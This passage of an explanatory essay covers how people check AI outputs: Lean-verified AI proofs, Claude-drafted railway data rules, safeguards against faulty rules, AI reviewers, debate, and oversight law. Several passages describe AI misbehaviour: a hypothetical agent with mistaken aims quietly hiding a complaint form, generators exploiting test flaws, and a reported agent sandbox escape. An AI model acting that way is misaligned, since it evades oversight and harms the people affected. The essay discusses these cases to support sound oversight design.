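That is about as long as a rule waits for the busy engineer in the earlier example, but computers can run many such checks at once and overnight. Hardware can limit these checks. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

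### A proof that nobody can explain yet

The checkers established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. Maier writes that no one, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its central inequality still rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. The Lean proof has no such gaps, but people can't follow it.

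Mathematicians want the explanation because they use the ideas in one proof to find others. Engineers want it because, when the requirements change, the operator will struggle to adapt a configuration that nobody understands, even if it passed every check.

Most people also have to accept the checkers' results on trust. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". The same is true of most published theorems, which few readers check, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a Lean check.

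### OpenAI's 377 results

Six weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377, spread over 722 papers. Each took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

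The checking was much less uniform. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 results, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. No one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the theorems in the papers. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for research mathematics. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code and shared a sign error. OpenAI had warned that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

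A theorem that comes with Lean code hasn't necessarily been proved in Lean either. By November, 290 of the theorems came with code, but for about 38 of them, roughly one in eight, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had published whatever code existed and hadn't claimed that it always covered the main theorem.

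A formal proof can also differ from the written one. Torres describes a paper showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written argument. The theorem is still proved, but a mistake in the written version could have gone undetected.

Some of the results were easy to confirm. One showed that the zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so there is little room for error. Other statements may depend on thousands of lines that nobody has vetted. In November, Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its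 statement means, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had checked them carefully.

With an exact checker, the time people need depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. That made the Riemann hypothesis unusually easy to confirm. But every new theorem has a new statement to confirm. At 30 minutes each, an expert would need about 24 working days to confirm 377 statements. A model that produces theorems fast enough can therefore overload the experts again, even though each check is much shorter.

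### Requirements that many outputs share

Engineers can often reuse a requirement, which mathematicians rarely can. The cost of a shared requirement is

*human time per output = time to write and check the requirement ÷ number of outputs it covers*

If a requirement takes ten hours to write and check and covers 50 outputs, that works out to 12 minutes per output.

In railway signalling, trains under ETCS, the European train control system, rely on track data such as speed limits and the positions of balises, which are transponders between the rails. In 2019, a French high-speed train under this system ran through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. Investigators then recommended that checks of such data explicitly use testing and formal proof. Every new line needs its own data, but the rules the data must satisfy come from common European standards.

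*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how the French company CLEARSY uses Claude to write these rules in a formal language. Claude reads the track database and drafts a rule. CLEARSY's Data Solver, an exact checker, applies the rule to the data, and a person reviews every draft before the company keeps it. Claude can propose changes but can't write to the official rule set.

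One rule requires two balises of the same group on the same stretch of track to be at least 5 metres apart. The solver tests every such pair and reports any that are too close, which takes about seven seconds on a demonstration database. If each of the 82 rules written so far took that long, the whole set would run in under ten minutes. Engineers run these checks before trains use the data, so the checks don't affect how fast a train can react.

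Lecomte and Germain list 147 rules from the standards, of which only 43 can be checked from the track data. The others depend on things like the behaviour of the equipment on board. Claude has drafted 22 of the 43, which together with 60 engineering guidelines and consistency checks make up a set of 82 rules. An operator told only that the data had passed 82 rules might not realise that most of the rules in the standards weren't among them.

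The solver is certified for safety-critical railway software, but the programs that convert the track data for it are not. If a converter dropped a balise, the solver could pass the data without checking that balise. This is one reason people at CLEARSY also review the converted data and the reported violations. The company hasn't yet published how many errors these reviewers catch, and it is still preparing to run the full rule set on its production databases.

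Software companies use exact checking too. Amazon's cloud division has a language called Cedar for writing rules about who may access what. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model, according to the Lean website. They then ran the same inputs through the model and the real software and compared the results. Although the proofs cover every input to the model, the real software could still differ from the model on inputs the engineers didn't try.

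### Designs without a right answer

An exact checker works only on questions with a yes-or-no answer. Whether a scheduling rule is good has no such answer by itself, because the rule can perform very well on most days and poorly on a few. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, point out that people have to decide whether average or worst-case performance matters, and under which conditions.

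Pipelines usually score rules on random samples of traffic, which can miss rare cases where a rule does badly. A heuristic analyser looks for those cases by searching for the inputs where the rule falls furthest short of the best possible solution.

Microsoft, for example, used a rule that sends small traffic flows along their shortest paths and then finds the best routes for the rest. An analyser found that the rule does badly when a few large flows share a bottleneck with many small ones, because the small flows take up capacity first and leave too little for the large ones.

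Karimi and colleagues gave a language model such cases and suggestions for fixing them. The resulting rules' worst case was about 28 times better than that of rules from FunSearch, an earlier system that evolves rules on random samples. On a larger network that the rules weren't designed for, their worst shortfall was 27%, compared with 46% for the original rule.

These analysers need a mathematical model of each rule, which the language models couldn't reliably write. The researchers therefore searched for hard cases only for the original rule and reused them to score its successors, though the successors may have weak spots of their own. The analysers are also too slow to run on every candidate, but an operator could run one on the few rules that reach the validation gate. The engineer would then review a short list of worst cases and decide whether they are likely enough to matter, which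 takes less time than searching for the cases.

### Four ways to contain a bad rule

An operator can also make it safer to use a rule that no expert has checked in detail. Four methods do this, and each leaves people with something to specify:

| Method | What people specify | Delay for each new rule | Extra work for each live decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict what the rule may do | Limits that every decision must respect | None | Checking the decision against the limits |
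| Approve the generator | The range of rules it may produce | None after the first approval | None |
| Switch to a proven controller | Warning signs and a backup rule | None | Checking for the warning signs |
| Release in stages | Measurements, trial periods and conditions for going back | Usually hours or days | None |

### Restricting what the rule may do

*From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) proposes VERA-TN, a system for transport networks, which carry traffic between a network's sites. A generated program may only rank the waiting requests and the possible paths for each one. Trusted code written by people does everything else. It finds the possible paths and discards any that are too slow. Before it reserves capacity, it checks that no link would be overloaded.

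Suppose a link has 10 gigabits per second free, and three requests want to use it:

| Request | Capacity needed | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

A program that ranks by priority admits A, finds that B no longer fits, and admits C, for a total priority of 5. A program that ranks the smallest first admits C and B, for a total of 4. The second ranking is worse, but neither can overload the link. A bad program wastes capacity or turns away the wrong customers, which may be costly, but it can't break the limits the trusted code enforces. This guarantee holds only if the trusted code is correct and its figures for each link are accurate.

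People still have to state what they want precisely enough for a machine. For instance, an operator may want to serve as much priority traffic as possible and use delay only to break ties. In the exact calculation that VERA-TN uses as a benchmark, the score is

*total priority of admitted requests − ε × total relative delay*

Relative delay is a request's delay divided by the longest delay it can tolerate, so it is never more than 1. With ten requests, the paper's formula sets ε (epsilon) at 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.045. The total delay penalty is then at most about 0.45, while admitting one more request, even of the lowest priority, adds at least 1. If ε were 0.5, the penalty could reach 5, and the benchmark might reject an important request to make the others faster.

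The study tested the approach with a search program, not a language model, and the program only adjusted ten numbers in a fixed formula. In 150 test cases, the resulting rules scored an average of 0.958 for priority traffic, compared with 0.952 for random search with the same budget and 0.940 for serving the highest priority first. The difference from random search is statistically significant but small. The study therefore supports separating generated code from trusted code, but it provides no evidence that a language model would find better rules.

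VERA-TN is designed to keep the language model out of live operation. The operator would convert the chosen program into ordinary code, so each decision would take only as long as the ranking and the checks. In a half-millisecond scheduler, the checks would have to be simple and run inside the same program, since O'Shea and colleagues found that just passing a request to another program can miss the deadline.

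### Approving the generator

If a generator can produce only acceptable outputs, nobody has to check them one by one. CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, comes with a computer-checked proof that the translation preserves what the program does. Its users can therefore check their source code without also checking the machine code. Meta's RADAR applies a less formal version of this idea when people approve a program that makes predictable edits and then accept its edits without checking each one.

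A language model doesn't qualify, because it can write almost anything and may answer the same request differently the next time. An operator can instead have the model help write a generator with a small range, then approve that. For the scheduler in the running example, the generator could vary two exponents in the usual formula:

*priority = (data rate now)ᵃ ÷ (recent average rate)ᵇ*

With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, the rule is proportional fair scheduling. If each exponent can take 11 values from 0 to 1, there are 121 possible rules. When *b* is 0, the rule ignores how little service a phone has had, so a phone with poor reception might never get a turn. The engineer could rule out those 11 settings and have a simulator test the other 110 under many traffic conditions. Software could then change the exponents as often as needed without human approval.

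However, such a generator can't produce rules outside its formula. Adding new terms might produce better rules, but ten exponents with 11 values each would allow about 26 billion combinations, too many to test individually. The engineer would then need a mathematical argument that covers all of them. The operator must also reapprove the generator whenever someone changes it.

### Switching to a proven controller

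A run-time safeguard lets a new rule operate until the system approaches a dangerous state, then hands control to a simpler rule that people already trust. Lui Sha described this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The new rule can be too complicated for anyone to verify, as long as the simpler rule and the switch to it are reliable.

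The switch has to happen while the backup can still prevent the harm. Suppose a base station serves one phone per half-millisecond slot and the operator wants no phone to wait more than 100 milliseconds. The backup rule serves all phones in turn. With 20 phones, one round takes 10 milliseconds, so the safeguard has to switch as soon as any phone has waited 90:

*latest switching time = 100 − 0.5 × number of phones (in milliseconds)*

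With 100 phones, it has to switch after 50 milliseconds. With 200 or more, a full round takes at least 100 milliseconds, so no switching time is early enough, and the operator has to relax the limit or accept fewer phones. A limit therefore guarantees nothing unless someone shows that the backup can meet it from every state in which it might take over.

This safeguard fits a very short deadline because it only compares each phone's waiting time with a number. It is also stricter than the base-station fallback described earlier, which takes over only when the AI's answer is late.

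An early switch reduces performance somewhat but does no lasting damage, so the operator can set the limit cautiously. However, the safeguard reacts only to what it measures. For example, a limit on waiting time would probably not have caught the weakness of the "cell-edge" rule, because no phone stopped receiving data. The operator also has to decide what happens after a switch. If the new rule gets control back immediately, it may cause the same problem again within milliseconds.

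### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a new rule first runs on a small part of the system. The operator extends it if the measurements stay good and otherwise rolls back to the old rule. If a faulty rule costs $10 an hour at each site, running it for an hour costs $100 at ten sites and $10,000 at all 1,000 of an operator's sites.

Frequent faults show up quickly even on a few sites. Each site has 2,000 slots a second, so a fault that affects one slot in a million appears about every eight minutes at one site and about every 50 seconds across ten. But if a fault occurs only when a stadium fills up, an hour's trial at ten quiet sites will miss it. Choosing the trial sites at random makes the comparison with the others fair, although the operator may want to add some difficult sites.

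The trial period delays the benefit of a good rule, just as human approval does. If the rule from the earlier example, which loses half its advantage every two hours, runs on 1% of sites for the first hour, 10% for the second and all of them after that, the operator receives about 52% of its total benefit. A five-hour wait for approval would leave 18%. Staged release therefore suits rules that stay useful for weeks much better than rules that are out of date within hours.

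People have to choose what to measure, how large a decline should trigger a rollback, and how long each stage lasts. They also need to know that the old version still works. At Knight Capital, removing the new code spread the fault to seven more servers. A rollback also can't recall a payment or message that someone has already received.

### How companies use AI reviewers

All of these methods need a written requirement or something to measure. An AI reviewer can check an output without either, for example by judging whether code does what its author seems to have intended.

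On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres writes, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find. The models didn't need a formal statement or a Lean version of the proof, but people had to judge whether the reported problems were real, a step the 17 million lines of Lean didn't require.

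Many software companies now use AI reviewers. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% said their organisation relies on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Kerner also reports that developers at 82% of respondents' organisations still manually review most or all AI-generated code, and that 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags.

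An AI reviewer may not save engineers any time if they check both the code and the AI's comments. Suppose the AI raises three false alarms per scheduling rule, and an engineer takes five minutes to dismiss each alarm. A 30-minute check then takes 45 minutes, and the engineer checks about 11 rules a day instead of 16.

In Murphy-Hill's survey of 2,590 developers, published in November 2026, developers who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with their reviews. This doesn't show that the tools are useless, because developers with the most reviews to do may be the most likely to try them, and might be even further behind without them. A company could test this by giving the tools to some teams at random. In the LeadDev survey, more respondents said that review had slowed since their organisation adopted AI (38%) than said it had sped up (25%), but this comparison includes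 the effect of having more code to review.

An AI reviewer can save time if it decides some cases alone, as it does in RADAR after several other checks. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that the company releases most of its low-risk changes without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If engineers release risky changes without asking for a review, a person must check their work until their record improves.

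### Critique and debate

An AI can help the expert find more faults instead of replacing the expert. In AI critique, a model lists possible problems and a person decides which are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to critique code, using examples in which people had inserted faults. The model caught more faults than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many faults as the model did alone, with fewer false reports.

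An improvement like this can be worth paying for even if reviews take as long as before. If 2% of outputs are faulty and each missed fault costs $20,000, raising the detection rate by 10 percentage points saves an average of $40 per review. But the result may not carry over to experts, since AI-written reviews didn't help the expert developers in the study cited earlier find more of the serious problems.

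In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. A single model could mislead the judge unchallenged, but an opponent has a reason to point out flaws in its argument. Supporters expect debate to favour the truth because a false claim should be easier to attack than to defend.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debates between models help human judges answer questions about stories they can't read. The models could support their arguments with quotations from the stories. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time.

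Software could confirm that the quotations were genuine, which gave the judges some facts they could rely on. An engineer who listens to two models argue about a scheduling rule may have no equally simple way to check a disputed claim about future traffic. The debate would still help if it reduced the disagreement to something the engineer could test, such as how the rule treats a phone that has just had a slow period. Both experiments are from 2024, so they are weak evidence about how well people can judge the arguments of today's much more capable models.

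### Mistakes that generator and reviewer share

A model is less useful for checking another model's answers if both make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that in one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

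Suppose a pipeline produces ten faulty outputs. Six contain slips, such as a missing line, and four come from misunderstanding the requirement. An AI reviewer catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings, because it tends to misread the requirement in the same way. On average, it catches 58% of the faulty outputs.

A second AI reviewer with the same detection rates would stop only 0.9 of the 4.2 faults that the first one missed, because most of them are misunderstandings. That would let 3.3 faults through, nearly twice the 1.8 that the operator might expect if the second reviewer also stopped 58%. A third would stop even fewer. An engineer who understands the requirement and catches 70% of both kinds of fault would stop 2.9 of the 4.2.

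Using a different model as the reviewer should help somewhat, and an analyst quoted by Kerner advises against letting the agent that wrote the code be its final validator. But results from Kim and colleagues suggest that models from different suppliers still make correlated errors. An exact checker doesn't tend to repeat the generator's reasoning errors, but if the same model writes both the output and the requirement, a misunderstanding can appear in both and pass the check. CLEARSY's reviewers therefore compare each of Claude's rules with its source clause in the railway standard.

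Recent models are also becoming harder to monitor, so an operator shouldn't assume an AI reviewer will detect when a generator exploits a flaw in its tests.

Before relying on an AI reviewer, an operator can test it with planted faults, as with human reviewers. The best faults to plant are ones that the generator produced and people later found, because the generator and the reviewer may both easily recognise invented faults.

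## What else is human review for, and what does the law require?

If an AI reviewer caught more planted faults in a test than any of an operator's engineers, then by the break-even rule the operator should probably stop paying engineers to check outputs. The operator might still need people for other reasons. Someone has to answer for the result, and the people it affects may have a claim to a human decision. Engineers also need to understand the system they run, and they must be able to correct an AI system whose aims turn out to be wrong.

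### Someone who answers for the result

A person is accountable for a decision if others can demand an explanation and impose consequences when the explanation is poor. An AI system can produce an explanation, but nobody can fine or dismiss it. People who know they will have to answer for a decision also have a reason to take care when making it.

A signature creates this kind of accountability only if the signer has grounds for signing. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that someone who approves an output because an unchecked AI reviewer passed it is certifying something that no person has reviewed.

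People can also be responsible for outputs they never reviewed individually. Under the rule the SEC enforced against Knight Capital, a broker's chief executive must certify every year that the firm's trading controls meet the requirements. Orders go out too fast for anyone to approve each one, but the chief executive is responsible for the limits on all of them. A network operator could similarly make one manager responsible for a design pipeline, provided the manager has the authority to stop it and to decide how many reviewers it has.

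### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

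In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's distraction, Uber's weak supervision of its drivers, and its failure to guard against their complacency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

The same thing can happen at a validation gate. Suppose an engineer checks 4,000 outputs a year, 2% of them are faulty, and the engineer stops 70% of the faulty ones. The engineer then stops 56 faults and misses 24. Management later doubles the workload without hiring anyone, and the detection rate halves because each check is half as long. The engineer again stops 56 faults but now misses 104. All 104 carry the engineer's approval, although management caused most of the increase.

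A manager who counts only the faults that reviewers stop would see no change between the two years. *Flow-by-Flow* describes this problem in general terms and cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion can reduce an examiner's hours per application. After such promotions, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Elish's argument does not undermine the case for accountability. It is an argument against assigning responsibility to people who lack the time, information or authority to exercise it, so whoever sets the reviewers' workload should answer for the faults they miss because of a heavier workload. Operators can also be at fault. The driver in Tempe had the job of watching the road, and excusing her completely would give other drivers less reason to watch it. But Uber could have acted on research on vigilance, which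 had long made it predictable that a person alone in a car that rarely errs would stop paying attention.

### Having a person decide

An authority is legitimate if the people under it have good reason to accept its decisions, including the ones they dislike. Accuracy alone doesn't give them that reason. For example, a court that convicted people without hearing them would be illegitimate even if it never convicted an innocent person.

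Human review can also give people a hearing with someone who has the power to change a decision. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant may want to explain that they missed payments while in hospital. Phone users have no comparable claim to a hearing about each half-millisecond allocation of radio spectrum, so this reason for human review depends heavily on what the machine decides.

A bank can often satisfy this requirement without having an employee approve every output. If its software refuses 10,000 applications a year, reviewing each refusal for ten minutes would take about 1,667 hours. If 5% of those applicants contest the refusal and each gets an hour with an employee, the total is 500 hours, and those applicants get a much better hearing. But people who don't know they can object, or can't face a dispute, would get no hearing. The bank would therefore have to tell applicants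 clearly that they can object, and audit a random sample of uncontested refusals.

Later review is not enough when a decision causes irreversible harm. Many people would also insist that a judge decide every prison sentence, however accurate the software. Better rules or audits can't meet that demand, because it concerns who makes the decision.

### Understanding the system

Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Developers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but reviews found fewer defects than the developers expected. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code through the team and led to alternative solutions. An operator that replaces its reviewers with a better fault detector loses these benefits, and its engineers lose practice.

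Engineers can learn from code just as well after its release as before, so this purpose doesn't require a validation gate. They also don't have to read every change, but they should choose their sample carefully. Suppose a system has 40 components and each changes 20 times a year. If engineers read a random tenth of the 800 changes, the chance that they read none of the changes to a given component is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so they would miss about five components entirely. Reading two changes to each component takes the same effort and covers every component.

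The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar loss of understanding across society. He worries that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). This could happen even if every output were correct.

### Correcting an AI system whose aims are wrong

Unlike a scheduling rule, which does what its formula specifies, an AI agent that plans its own steps may pursue an aim its developers never intended, for example because its training rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. An agent trained to reduce customer complaints might gradually make a company's complaint form harder to find, through small website changes that each look like tidying up.

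An engineer who approved those changes one at a time could easily miss the pattern. It would be more useful to audit whole sequences of the agent's work, and to choose the sample at random after the work is done, so that the agent can't predict which tasks someone will examine. People also need to be able to stop the agent, undo what it has done and retrain it.

Individual approval makes most sense for actions that could weaken this power to correct, such as an agent changing its own permissions, switching off its logs or training its successor. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and three are of this kind, an expert who needs 30 minutes per action would spend an hour and a half reviewing those three, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. Fixed software should identify the three, because an agent with the wrong aims can't be trusted to report them.

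The power to stop an agent also has to work in practice. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

### Three legal texts

Laws on human oversight differ in how closely a person must be involved:

| Text | What it covers | General requirement | Human involvement in individual cases |
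|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Two people must confirm each remote biometric identification, with some exceptions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person | No decision may rest solely on automated processing, with three exceptions | A person takes part in each decision, or under two of the exceptions steps in on request |
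| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force | No general requirement to approve each target |

### Article 14: oversight that works

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is part of certain regulated products. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

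None of these duties requires a person to approve an output before it takes effect, so a human on the loop can be enough. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists an AI system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic as high-risk. An operator could not practically approve every light change, but could watch the junctions and return the lights to fixed timings if something went wrong.

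The same list excludes AI that optimises a digital network, because such AI has no direct safety function. The operator in the running example therefore probably has no duty under Article 14 to oversee its scheduler, although the list accompanies guidelines that are still in draft.

Article 14 does require people to confirm each match in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. No one may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less protection when a strong resemblance misleads both people, and the work grows with every match. If each person spends five minutes on a match, 200 matches a day take more than 33 hours of staff time. The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers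 it disproportionate.

Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the Annex III uses from August 2026, but an amending law, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force in July 2026 and postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

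### Testing whether oversight is effective

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or response time, so regulators will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but testers need a drill to find out whether operators press it in time, and planted faults to find out whether they recognise bad outputs. Either test could also show that overseers have too little time for the alerts they receive.

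Software can take over part of the work. Besanson proposes translating legal duties such as those in Article 14 into rules that SARC enforces while an agent works. The software checks strict limits before an action, looks for less serious breaches afterwards, and sends cases that need judgement to a person. For auditors to review later, it also records which rules applied to every action, where it checked them, and what happened as a result. If a purchasing agent placed a disastrous order, this record would help establish who was responsible by showing whether a manager had approved it, the spending limit was too high, or the check had failed.

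In simulated purchasing tasks, the system broke no strict limits as long as the software could recognise every violation. When Besanson made the checks less reliable, violations got through roughly in line with the checks' error rate. If a limit were badly chosen, the record would still show full compliance, but with the wrong rule. Besanson therefore presents SARC as a way to make duties enforceable and auditable, not as proof that a company complies with the law.

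### Article 22: more than a signature

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan can qualify. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

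Article 22 still applies to a decision if an employee signs whatever the software proposes. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities call for meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

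The European Commission wants to relax Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with listed exceptions and objects to the Commission abandoning that approach. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must still agree a final text with the European Parliament, and Article 22 stays as it is until then.

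### Directive 3000.09: judgement before the decision

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The directive permits both kinds. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explains that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

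Much of that judgement comes before any engagement. Some weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before forces use them in the field. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the military must test it again. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or prompt the operator for further input.

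Supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks don't need the senior review. A crew might have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so approving each shot could take too long. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

Critics find these terms too loose. Mark Gubrud, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2015 about the directive's first version, objected that a weapon classed as semi-autonomous could identify and attack targets on its own without certification. "Appropriate" is also hard to enforce, because a commander and a critic can disagree about what it means and have no figure or test to settle it. But if a stricter rule required a person to confirm every target, people could end up approving targets as routinely as they click through permission prompts, with far worse consequences.

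### Can an oversight rule excuse a bad system?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies make matters worse by giving officials a reason to adopt faulty or controversial systems they might otherwise have rejected.

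Suppose a city wants to buy software that scores families by the risk of child neglect, and tests show that it overestimates the risk for poor families. A rule that a social worker must make the final decision may persuade the council to buy it anyway. If the social worker follows nearly every score, the families are no better off than without the rule. When a case goes wrong, the supplier and the city can both say the social worker decided, which is the situation Elish describes.

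Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight and doesn't let it replace other safeguards. This oversight is aimed especially at risks that remain after a provider has met the law's other requirements for high-risk systems. The article also names automation bias. But making people aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it, and *Flow-by-Flow* notes that explaining an AI's output to reviewers has often failed to reduce their over-reliance on it.

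Some combinations of people and AI work well, as in the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. But that trial is evidence for one particular division of work, and an agency that has never tested its own can't use the trial to defend it.

Removing people from the process would not solve the problem Green describes either, and he doesn't propose it. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, with public review and approval before they adopt the system. These requirements would slow down useful systems as well as harmful ones, and the evidence could become outdated when the software changes. But they sensibly put the burden of proof on the organisation that relies on a human reviewer as a safeguard.

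### The public dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies began to argue publicly about how many decisions people should ever hand to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He urged his listeners to reject this view, which he said people in the industry hold because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). Ball's essay version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), followed on 18 November and states his own views.

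A week later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). On this view, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over these decisions to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Critics told Axios it would be a slippery slope towards giving up free will.

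The report linked this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

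Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligent AI, but he has also backed technology to link human brains with computers so that people keep an advantage.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he argued AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which would be wrong even if an autocrat decided faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as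 driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accepted that AI might need limits when it helps build the next AI systems.

Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him on that point. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his own earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

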